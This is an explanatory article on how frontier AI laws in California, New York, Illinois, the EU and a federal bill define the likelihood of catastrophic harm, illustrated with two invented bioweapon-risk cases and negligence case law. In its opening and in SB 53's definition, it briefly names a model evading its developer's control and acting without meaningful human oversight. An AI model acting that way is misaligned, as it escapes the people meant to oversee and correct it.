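# How frontier AI laws define the likelihood of catastrophe

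## The laws and why the size of the probability matters

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Legislators wrote them because they worried that such a model might help someone release a biological weapon, attack computer networks on its own, or escape its developer's control. These events may be very unlikely but could do enormous harm, so each law has to set how likely a harm must be before a company has to act on it. The drafters did this with adjectives, such as "unreasonable" risk or "foreseeable and material" risk, without giving a number. A lawyer or auditor with a forecast of one in ten million must therefore decide whether so small a chance counts.

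The American laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The enacted state laws also count the computing used for later fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data. They place their heaviest duties on large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. The European Union sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that EU regulators can also designate smaller models directly.

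California's SB 53 supplied the pattern for most of the American texts. Its central term is "catastrophic risk", and the definition, in the copy that the AI-law archive AGORA keeps as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has several parts. There must be "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have done one of three things in it:

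- given expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. The European law is broader. According to CSIS, it covers infrastructure disruption, rights violations and environmental harm, among other things.

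### The texts side by side

California's legislature passed SB 1047, the earliest of the American texts, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass-casualty or very costly events. New York's lawmakers kept that prohibition in the RAISE Act, which they passed in June 2025 as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed that version, including the prohibition, and adopted California's definition instead. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for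 Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Newsom had already signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Illinois came third, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Its provisions take effect in two stages (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). As of September 2026, Congress had enacted no comprehensive AI framework (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026). The federal bill in the table, the FRONTIER Act, went to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

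| Text | Status | In force | Likelihood words | Severity threshold | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Veto, September 2024 | Never | "unreasonable risk" | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | Take reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk |
| California SB 53 | Law | 1 January 2026 | "foreseeable and material risk" | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework |
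| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Repealed by the 2026 amendment | Superseded | "unreasonable risk" | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages | No release at unreasonable risk |
| New York RAISE Act, March 2026 text | Law | 1 January 2027 | "foreseeable and material risk" | As SB 53 | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 | "foreseeable and material risk" | As SB 53 | The same, with a yearly independent audit |
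| EU AI Act | Law | Duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2025 | "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects | No figure | Assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill, in committee | Not law | "foreseeable and material risk" | As SB 53 | Framework and audit; for the largest developers, benefits must outweigh risk |

A frontier AI framework is the document in which a developer states how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. Systemic risk is the EU's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

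The California, New York and Illinois laws define how large a harm must be almost entirely in figures, including a threshold of more than 50 casualties, but they describe how probable it must be with two adjectives and no figures. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to those of California and New York, so a court that interprets the adjectives in one state will, in practice, interpret them for all three.

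The laws' wording on likelihood varies much less than the consequences of how it is interpreted. Under SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, a risk that crossed the threshold would have kept a model off the market, and New York's penalties went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The current laws contain no such ban. Their likelihood wording determines which risks a developer has to assess, describe and report, and which statements about risk could be false or misleading. The maximum penalties are also lower. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) lists them as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois, and $1 million per violation in California. CSIS interprets this history as a sorting process in which the most demanding proposals failed and those closest to existing industry practice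 became law.

The FRONTIER Act would bring back a power to stop a model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, describes emergency orders that the Secretary of Commerce could use to suspend a model that presents an "imminent" catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. The bill would also bar states from imposing their own new obligations on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting, a clause aimed at the three state laws in the table.

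### Two invented cases

Each of these laws combines a likelihood element with a description of the harm. The likelihood element is the wording that sets how probable a harm must be before a legal duty applies, such as "unreasonable risk". The severity threshold is how much harm an event must cause for the law to cover it, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

Under a severity threshold, an incident that kills 51 people counts the same as one that kills a billion. In the opening findings of SB 53, California's legislature wrote that safety will depend in part on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but the law's definition does not distinguish between harms above the threshold. The extra size of a very large harm can therefore make a legal difference only through the likelihood wording or a separate weighing of risks.

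Two cases with fixed numbers show the difficulty. In both, a developer has released a frontier model that can give expert-level help with a biological weapon. No public source offers this help, and the developer's safeguards leave some chance that a user gets it.

Case A is a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of a single incident that kills 60 people.

Case B is a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million of a single incident that kills one billion people.

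The cases take the probabilities as known, though no real developer knows them. Sixty deaths meet the threshold of more than 50 in the three state laws and the FRONTIER Act. They would not have met the threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries in New York's first text, unless the incident also seriously injured another 40 people or did a billion dollars of damage. SB 1047 has no figure for "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide whether 60 was enough. Case B meets every numerical threshold in the table.

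Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. For Case A that is 1/1,000 × 60, or 0.06 deaths a year. For Case B it is 1/10,000,000 × 1,000,000,000, or 100 deaths a year. By this measure, Case B is about 1,700 times worse. Both figures are averages that no actual year would match, and in Case B almost every year would bring no deaths. A regulator who watched for a century would have roughly a 1 in 10 chance of seeing the incident in Case A and a 1 in 100,000 chance in Case B.

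A de minimis floor, a probability below which a decision-maker ignores a risk however large the harm, reverses the ranking. Suppose a regulator sets the floor at one in a million per year. The regulator would still consider Case A, which is a thousand times more likely than that, but would ignore Case B, which is a tenth as likely, despite its billion deaths. A developer with money for only one safeguard would spend it on Case A under this floor, but on Case B under expected loss. The rule must also specify the period, because over a century Case B's chance adds up to 1 in 100,000, which is above a floor of one in a million.

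The fanatical reading is the opposite extreme from a high floor. Under it, any probability, however small, can dominate the decision if the possible loss is large enough. Philosophers call the view behind it fanaticism, and comparing risks by expected loss leads to it whenever the possible loss has no limit. Even if the loss is limited to the eight billion people now alive, a yearly chance of 1 in 133 billion of killing everyone has the same expected loss as Case A, and any higher chance outranks it. If the deaths of people not yet born also count, an even smaller probability is enough to outrank Case A.

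American negligence law has long had a rule for weighing the cost of a precaution against the probability of harm. Judge Learned Hand stated it in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank. Under the Hand formula, a person owes a precaution if its burden B is less than the probability P of the harm times the loss L, or B < P × L, where P × L is the expected loss in money. If a life is valued at $10 million, for illustration, a developer would owe a precaution that eliminated Case A's risk if it cost less than $600,000 a year, and one that eliminated Case B's if it cost less than $1 billion a year. The formula has no floor under P and no ceiling on L, so anyone who applies it literally to catastrophes adopts the fanatical reading. The formula bears most directly on SB 1047, whose duty of "reasonable care" is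 a negligence term. Among the American texts, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to writing expected loss into a statute. It sets a model's anticipated benefits against its catastrophic risks, taking into account the "probability and magnitude" of both.

### From a forecast to a decision

None of the texts tells its reader outright whether to apply a floor, and a reader who begins with that choice may be arguing about the wrong probability. The work goes better in this order:

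1. Find what the likelihood words attach to. The chance that a model gives a user dangerous instructions is one quantity, and the chance that more than 50 people die as a result is another, usually much smaller. A forecast of the first cannot answer a legal question about the second.
2. Settle what the words mean, from the rest of the statute and from the older law in which courts have already construed them. "Unreasonable" invites a weighing of costs against risks in a way that "foreseeable" does not.
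3. Estimate the probability of that event, over a stated period and with the developer's safeguards in place.
4. Decide whether a probability of that size counts. For Case A this step is short, because it survives the floor of one in a million and has a real expected loss besides. Case B turns on it entirely.
5. Have someone other than the developer check the decision. Illinois will require a yearly independent audit of compliance from 2028, while the FRONTIER Act would have licensed outside bodies judge whether the largest developers' mitigation is adequate.

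## Applying "unreasonable risk of critical harm"

The phrase "unreasonable risk" still matters to lawyers, even though SB 1047 never took effect and New York has repealed its ban. Courts have applied the phrase in negligence suits for decades, and someone injured by a frontier model could bring such a suit today without relying on any AI statute.

### How the wording of SB 1047 changed

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and legislators amended it ten times before passing it, according to the version history in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. The amendments changed both the words the bill used for likelihood and what those words applied to.

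| Version (2024) | Likelihood words | What they attached to | If the developer fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | "reasonably exclude the possibility" | The model having, or nearly having, a hazardous capability | Full safety duties |
| 16 April | The same | The same | The same, but seeking the exemption became optional |
| 5 June | "reasonable assurance" | The model lacking a hazardous capability | Full safety duties |
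| 20 June | "reasonable assurance" and "unreasonable risk" | The model causing or enabling critical harm | No release if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can" |
| Final, August | "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk" | The model causing or materially enabling critical harm | No release if there was an unreasonable risk that it "will" |

The February text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) based a developer's duties on what its model could do. Before training started, the developer had to determine whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability. A capability was hazardous if someone could use it to cause a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, that would be significantly harder to cause without the model. The developer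 also had to leave a safety margin, so a model that "may come close" failed, and had to allow for changes that others might make after training. A developer who could make this "positive safety determination" was exempt from most of the bill's other duties. Otherwise, the developer had to build a shutdown mechanism, write a safety protocol and certify compliance every year.

This rule was strict about small probabilities. "Possibility" has no lower limit, and the word "reasonably" referred to the quality of the developer's grounds for excluding it. Test results that left a 1 per cent chance of a hidden bioweapons capability would probably not have been enough. A developer who failed the test could still release the model but took on safeguards and paperwork, which makes such a low threshold easier to defend. Cases A and B both fail the test because in each the model can already give expert-level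 help with a biological weapon, so the chance of a hazardous capability is 100 per cent. The figures of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million describe the chance of an attack, so they don't affect the determination.

The February draft also defined foreseeability without requiring an estimate of probability. A risk was reasonably foreseeable if, by the time of release, another developer of a comparable model or a body such as the US AI Safety Institute had identified it. A one-in-ten-million risk would therefore have counted as foreseeable if a rival developer had identified it.

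By 16 April, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) had made the determination an optional "limited duty exemption". A developer who claimed it wrongly but in good faith would still comply if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the other duties. The bill still used the words "reasonably exclude the possibility" at that point. By 5 June, it instead granted the exemption on "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability, as shown in the text that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) reprints with the committee's own changes.

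"Reasonable assurance" is a standard of confidence, which financial auditors use to mean a high but not absolute level. The bill's only definition was that the phrase "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". This allowed some doubt, but the bill did not specify whether the acceptable chance of being wrong was one in twenty or one in a million.

The committee's amendments of 20 June abolished the exemption, so every developer of a covered model had to assess the model's risks. They also replaced "hazardous capability" throughout with the risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. Under earlier drafts, developers had to "refrain" from releasing a model while an unreasonable risk remained. The committee's staff checked the verb in Merriam-Webster and concluded that it arguably required a developer only to try its best not to release the model. The new clause prohibited release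 if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "can cause or enable" a critical harm.

In August, "reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance", and the text that the California Legislature finally passed prohibited releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "will cause or materially enable" a critical harm. The change from "can" to "will" drew less attention than the change to "care", but it matters more to anyone using a forecast. The models in Cases A and B can both enable a mass-casualty attack, so the cases differ in likelihood only under the final wording, which concerns whether the model will enable one. That probability is 1 in 1,000 a year in Case A and 1 in 10 million a year in Case B.

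The final bill required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It also prohibited them from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk existed. The prohibition had no exception for developers who had been careful, so a company that took every sensible precaution and still ended up with a dangerous model would have met the first requirement but been unable to release the model.

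The legislature also did not tell courts how to weigh probability. It listed four considerations for judging reasonable care, all concerning process: the quality of the safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similar models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed risks. The yearly compliance statement had to cover the "nature and magnitude" of the critical harms a model might reasonably cause and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them, but not the likelihood of each harm.

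### Who pressed for the changes

The California Chamber of Commerce criticized the exemption as a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer had to decide whether its model qualified before training it, but could not know what the model could do until afterward. The committee quoted this argument when it abolished the exemption. It also objected to having an exemption at all, reasoning that it made little sense to exempt some very large models from a bill based on the idea that such models are inherently risky.

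The change to "reasonable care" owed more to the AI company Anthropic. In a letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) objected that the state could sue over a protocol that failed to give "reasonable assurance" even if no harm had occurred. The company argued that officials might be wrong about what prevents catastrophes, because best practice was still a research problem. It proposed that the state enforce honesty about protocols and intervene against imminent catastrophic risks, but otherwise hold a developer liable only after a catastrophe. The quality of the developer's protocol would then help decide whether it had exercised "reasonable care". The legislature adopted that factor almost as Anthropic had framed it. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* relays a TechCrunch report that many of the August changes followed the company's suggestions.

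Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, explained the new wording in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He wrote that models can behave in unexpected ways and that nobody could foresee every potential harm. "Reasonable care" was also the most common standard in existing tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence.

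Anthropic's preference for liability after the event works much better for Case A than for Case B. At $10 million per life, the incident in Case A does $600 million of damage, which a large developer could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit justifies spending up to $600,000 a year on prevention. The incident in Case B does $10 quadrillion of damage, but a company worth $1 trillion can lose only $1 trillion, and a 1 in 10 million chance of losing it justifies spending just $100,000 a year. A developer that responded only to liability would spend less on the risk with the larger expected loss. The main way to correct this is enforcement before any harm occurs, which the August amendments cut back.

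### The complaint that developers would have to prove safety

Throughout the spring and summer, critics said that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model could lead to catastrophe. In a letter, researchers at Caltech called this "virtually impossible". The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that coders would have to "predict every possible use of their model". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) collected these statements and responded that, when the Caltech letter appeared, the bill's text required reasonable assurance and expressly said this did not mean full or practical certainty.

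That reply is correct for the text it cites. It works less well for the drafts of February to April, which did require a developer to exclude a "possibility", with an added margin. Critics still overstated the consequence, since a developer who could not exclude it had another lawful way to release the model. After August, little of the complaint still applied. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that under reasonable care, no one ever has to "prove" anything. That is a fair description of the duty of care, but it fits the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk less well, because a developer would have needed some basis for believing that its model fell outside the ban.

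The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a narrower objection about small probabilities. The version of the bill then before the Assembly required a company officer to certify, under penalty of perjury, the nature and magnitude of possible critical harms. The firm argued that an officer might face criminal liability for leaving out a dire consequence "regardless of likelihood". Lawyers would respond by listing every conceivable catastrophe, and regulators would learn nothing from the lists.

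The perjury part of this objection was weak. Perjury in California requires a person to state as true something they know to be false, and Wiener replied that good-faith mistakes and wrong predictions were not perjury. An officer who honestly judged Case B too remote to mention would have committed no crime, and the August amendments removed the perjury clause anyway. The part about disclosure was stronger. Harms that a model might "reasonably" cause is a loose standard, and an officer has good reason to list too many harms rather than risk an omission that looks terrible in hindsight. Requiring an estimated likelihood beside each harm would have solved much of the problem, but no version of the bill did so.

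Brookings judged that reasonable assurance had probably demanded more of developers than reasonable care, but that reasonable care had hundreds of years of precedent. It expected the change to make safety less rigorous and the law more certain. That legal certainty is limited, however. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an explanatory document on the final bill, defines an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable". In its 21 August letter to the governor, Anthropic (2024) concluded that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but still worried about how auditors would measure compliance with a phrase like "reasonable care".

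### The veto, and New York's ban

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and the likelihood wording was not among the reasons he gave. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill might give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted regulation to be based on empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

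Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he did not argue that the harms were too improbable to regulate. A developer facing Case B might quote his calls for evidence and for a focus on "demonstrable" risks. Those calls do bear on how a regulator should establish a probability, but they concern the quality of the evidence, not how high the probability must be. Newsom did not write that he rejected the "unreasonable risk" standard or supported a de minimis floor, so a lawyer who cites the veto for either position misstates it.

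New York's legislature passed its own ban nine months later. Under the June 2025 text of the RAISE Act, a large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The act's higher casualty threshold excluded Case A, even though Case A is 10,000 times more likely than Case B. The ban could still apply to Case B, depending on what "unreasonable" meant.

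New York's lawmakers also wrote a causation rule that came closer to setting a minimum likelihood than anything in SB 1047. When the harm came through a human attacker, it counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, if the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the attacker's conduct, and if that conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. Defence counsel in Case B would have relied on the word "probable". How much the word requires is uncertain, because judges have long used the phrase "natural and probable consequences" without requiring that a consequence be more likely than not. Still, an attack with a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million is far from probable in any ordinary sense, and a court might well have dismissed the case on this ground without deciding whether the risk was unreasonable.

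Governor Hochul signed the June text in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The March 2026 amendment removed both the ban and the term "critical harm", so no court had to decide how to apply the standard.

### How courts weigh an unreasonable risk

The usual starting point is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm* (2010), a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. It does not bind courts, but they cite it often. Section 3 defines negligence as a failure to exercise reasonable care under all the circumstances and names three primary factors:

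- the foreseeable likelihood that the conduct will result in harm;
- the foreseeable severity of the harm;
- the burden of precautions that would eliminate or reduce the risk.

These are the terms of the Hand formula in words. Liability becomes more likely as the likelihood or severity of the harm increases. The section sets no likelihood below which severity stops mattering, and it doesn't require courts to multiply likelihood by severity, which few do in practice. California courts usually instruct juries to compare the defendant with a reasonably careful person in the same situation. A jury may find that such a person would ignore a 1 in 10 million chance of harm, but that verdict would rest on the facts of one case, and another jury could find the opposite.

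Federal courts have interpreted the phrase "unreasonable risk" in regulatory statutes. The Consumer Product Safety Act lets the Consumer Product Safety Commission set a safety standard if the standard is reasonably necessary to reduce an "unreasonable risk of injury". In *Southland Mower Co. v. CPSC* (1980), lawnmower manufacturers challenged a standard meant to keep hands and feet away from the blades, which injured about 77,000 people a year. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied a balancing test that it compared to the one in tort law. The severity of the injury, "factored by the likelihood", had to offset the harm the regulation imposed on manufacturers and consumers. The court upheld most of the standard but struck out a test for feet reaching the blade through the discharge chute, because the Commission had too little evidence that people were hurt that way.

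An earlier decision of the same court, *Aqua Slide 'N' Dive Corp. v. CPSC* (1978), involved the same probability as Case B. The Commission had required warning signs and a ladder chain on swimming pool slides to prevent people from breaking their necks. The court put the chance of paralysis at about one in 10 million, less than the chance of being killed by lightning. If the statute contained a probability floor, the court could have stopped there. Instead, it considered whether the signs and chains would work and how they would affect the use of slides, found the Commission's evidence thin, and set those requirements aside. The injury was terrible but befell one person at a time, and nothing in the court's reasoning suggests that the same probability would carry less weight if a billion people were at risk.

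*Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) shows that a court can find a regulation's costs too high for the risk it reduces. The Toxic Substances Control Act then allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to restrict a chemical that presented an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment, but required it to use the least burdensome adequate measure. The agency banned most uses of asbestos, and the Fifth Circuit overturned most of the ban. For three product groups (pipe, shingles and roof coatings), the ban would have cost industry $200 million to $300 million and saved about seven lives over 13 years, or roughly $30 million to $40 million per life. The judges did not believe Congress had considered this reasonable. They noted that swallowed toothpicks could be expected to kill more than a dozen Americans over the same period. They also held that unquantified benefits could decide a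 close case but could not make up for a large shortfall in quantified ones.

Congress changed that law in 2016. The agency must now decide whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk without considering costs, which it weighs only when choosing how to respond. *Corrosion Proof Fittings* is therefore a poor guide to the current toxic substances law, but it still helps to interpret "unreasonable" in statutes that do not exclude costs, since Congress had to amend the law to exclude them. The California and New York legislatures wrote no such exclusion, so a court would most likely have weighed probability, severity and burden together under both texts. However, all these rulings are federal and concern other statutes, so a California or New York judge could have declined to follow them.

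### Working the two cases

The Hand formula's ceilings of $600,000 a year for Case A and $1 billion a year for Case B assume a precaution that eliminates the risk. Few precautions do, so in practice the formula compares a measure's cost with the part of the risk it removes. A filter that halved the risk would be worth up to $300,000 a year in Case A and up to $500 million a year in Case B, where the chance would fall from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 20 million.

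If the filter costs $2 million a year to run, a developer can reasonably decline to install it in Case A, even though the attack is far more likely there, but must install it in Case B. A probability floor of one in a million would excuse the developer in Case B, but a court could not derive that floor from the Restatement or any of the three rulings.

Under the bans on release, the relevant burden may be the loss of the model itself. If no filter exists and the only way to avoid the risk is to keep the model off the market, the burden is the benefit its users would have gained beyond what they could get from the next best model. Under a balancing test, a model in Case B would pass if that extra benefit exceeded $1 billion a year, which is only a few dollars per user for a product with hundreds of millions of users. So even a literal application of expected loss does not automatically ban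 the model in Case B. It would ban the model if the possible loss were much larger, for instance if a court also counted generations never born, and nothing in the phrase prevents an advocate from arguing for that.

Taken at face value, the billion-dollar figure passes the test in *Corrosion Proof Fittings*. The precaution would prevent an average of 100 deaths a year at $10 million each, at most a third of the cost per death prevented that the court refused to accept for asbestos pipe and roofing. But unlike the asbestos case, Case B has no record of people dying from the cause in question.

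### What restrains the billion-dollar figure

Foreseeability limits the size of the loss as well as its likelihood. The Restatement counts the severity that a reasonable developer would foresee, which may be less than the worst outcome anyone can imagine. A developer would struggle to argue that a biological attack was an unforeseeable kind of harm, because the legislature's findings in SB 1047 named biological weapons. The developer could more easily dispute the scale of the harm. If a court accepted that a reasonable developer would foresee 10,000 deaths rather than a billion, the expected loss at the same probability would fall from $1 billion to $10,000 a year. A developer whose own risk reports discuss pandemics that kill a large share of humanity would find this argument hard to make.

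Proof is the more serious obstacle. The attorney general or an injured plaintiff would have had to persuade a court that the chance was 1 in 10 million, and a different estimate would greatly change how much the precaution is worth. It is worth $10 million a year if the true chance is 1 in 1 billion, and $100 billion a year if the chance is 1 in 100,000. No one has a record of past attacks that would show which estimate is right, and California judges may exclude expert opinion that rests on speculation. A court would therefore probably have turned to the four considerations in the bill and asked whether the developer had investigated the risk properly and kept up with its peers. If no comparable company spent close to $1 billion a year on one hazard, that would have counted in the developer's favour, though the legislature made the comparison "relevant but not conclusive".

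The causation requirement excludes risk that would exist without the developer. The final SB 1047 excluded harms that the developer had not caused or materially enabled, and according to the section-by-section summary, judges would ask whether the attacker could have done the same harm anyway. If half the chance in Case B would remain without this model, the developer is responsible for a 1 in 20 million chance of $500 million in harm. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, but only in sources "other than a covered model". A developer therefore could not have used that exclusion by showing that a rival's frontier model gave the same instructions. The developer might have made that argument under the general causation rule, but the bill did not make clear which rule would prevail.

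The bill's remedies also set a practical limit. The state could collect civil penalties against a developer only for a violation that caused harm or posed an "imminent risk or threat to public safety", and a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million would hardly qualify. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a model that cost $500 million to train, that is $50 million, a twentieth of the precaution's value in Case B. An injunction, a court order to stop or change course, might have reached Case B in time. The clause on injunctions did not require critical harm to be imminent or to have occurred, and Anthropic criticised it for that reason, although Brookings described the final bill as letting the attorney general sue only in those circumstances. Calvin pointed out that California courts grant injunctions only against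 wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. The injury in Case B would be irreparable, so the argument would have been about whether so small a chance of it amounts to a threat.

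## Applying "foreseeable and material risk"

California's SB 53 replaced "unreasonable risk" with "a foreseeable and material risk", and New York and Illinois copied the phrase. The new definition concerns only how likely and how serious the harm is, not the cost of preventing it. A developer deciding whether its model presents a catastrophic risk therefore can't argue, as a defendant in a negligence suit can, that a precaution would have cost more than the risk justified. How small a probability the definition covers depends on what "foreseeable" and "material" mean and on the event they apply to.

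### The event whose probability matters

The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies "foreseeable and material" to the risk that a developer's work will contribute to harm above the severity threshold in a single incident involving one of the three listed kinds of model conduct. The relevant probability is that all of these things happen together. In a biological attack, a user has to get past the safeguards, the model has to give expert-level help, someone has to make and release the weapon, and more than 50 people have to die or be seriously injured. The annual probabilities in Cases A and B, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million, are for the whole sequence.

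The risk must be that the developer's work "will" contribute to such harm. The harm need not be likely, since an engineer can speak of a small risk that a bridge will collapse, but a bare possibility is not enough. Summaries of the law tend to omit this distinction. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law-firm alert, changes "will materially contribute" to "could cause". Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* also uses "could" and leaves out "material". A compliance team working from either summary would list everything a model might conceivably do, which is far more than the statute covers.

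The phrase "materially contribute" sets the causal link required between the model and the harm. *SB 53* (2025), a July 2025 staff analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, tied the definition to advice from the governor's expert working group. The group had urged policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", meaning the risk that models add to what search engines and other existing tools already create. A forecaster should therefore leave out attacks that would have succeeded just as well without the model. But the model need not be the only cause, or even a necessary one. If it saved attackers a year of failed experiments, a court could find a material contribution even though they might eventually have succeeded without it.

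Legislators rewrote most of the event during the summer of 2025:

| Element | Text of 8 July 2025 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood words | "foreseeable and material risk" | The same |
| Casualties | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than 50 |
| Financial harm | Over $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | Over $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, ignoring falls in share value |
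| Scope of the event | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts an attack or assists in one | The model attacks with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
| Publicly available information | No exclusion | Excluded |

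The committee's July amendments lowered the casualty threshold, which brought Case A, with its 60 deaths, within the definition. Most of the other changes came later and went the opposite way. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025) and dated September, describes these later changes as a response to the bill's opponents.

The new limits exclude some serious events. Suppose a poisoner uses a model to make a toxin and kills 15 people in each of eight cities. The July text would have counted all 120 deaths as one scheme, but under the enacted text a court might treat each city as a separate incident, with too few deaths to qualify. The enacted text doesn't cover a $2 billion attack on a bank if a criminal directs the model step by step, because a human is overseeing the model. If a model acting autonomously stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency, the theft would probably qualify,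 since the act defines property to include intangible property.

Most of the definition of the event has narrowed since July, but the words describing its likelihood have stayed the same, so they now apply to smaller probabilities. For example, an autonomous cyberattack that does a billion dollars of damage is less likely than any cyberattack that does that much damage, with or without a human in charge.

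The act's three exclusions apply however probable the harm is. A developer can disregard a risk from information that people can already find in substantially similar form, even if the chance of a mass poisoning is 1 in 10. The public source must be something "other than a foundation model", so a developer can cite a textbook but not a rival's chatbot. None of the exclusions covers Case A or Case B, in which only the model offers the dangerous help.

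The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) repeats California's definition and exclusions. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate passed. The surrounding provisions differ among the states, and some of those differences affect how a court might interpret the definition.

### What "foreseeable" requires

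California courts had a settled approach to foreseeability long before SB 53. In November 1974, a car hit a telephone booth and severely injured Charles Bigbee, who was standing inside. Bigbee sued the companies responsible for the booth, alleging that a defective door had trapped him, and the trial judge dismissed the claims against them without a trial. Chief Justice Rose Bird reversed that decision in *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone & Telegraph Co* (1983) because reasonable jurors could disagree about whether the accident was foreseeable.

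According to LexPlug's summary of *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone and Telegraph Co*, an event is foreseeable if it is "likely enough" that a prudent person, given the conditions of modern life, would allow for it. It need not be more probable than not. The booth stood 15 feet from a major high-speed road, and a similar accident had happened before. The companies argued that such accidents were rare. According to *Colich & Sons v. Pacific Bell*, a 1988 California decision excerpted by the legal research service Alexi, Bird answered that if they were rare, insurance against them was probably available, so liability would not unduly burden the companies.

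Under this test, a rare event can be foreseeable. Probability still plays some role, but how likely is "likely enough" depends on what a prudent person would do, and prudent people take more notice of a small chance when more is at stake. Bird also wrote that a defendant need foresee only the general character of an event, not exactly how it happens. The developer in Case B would find it hard to call a biological attack unforeseeable, because the legislature's findings in SB 53 name biological attacks as a concern.

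The developer could still argue that a prudent person ignores a chance of 1 in 10 million. People usually do, but few of their decisions put a billion lives at risk. If the developer has estimated the chance and discussed it in an internal report, it has already taken the risk into account, which makes it awkward to claim that no prudent company would. Case A is much simpler because any prudent company would consider a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing 60 people.

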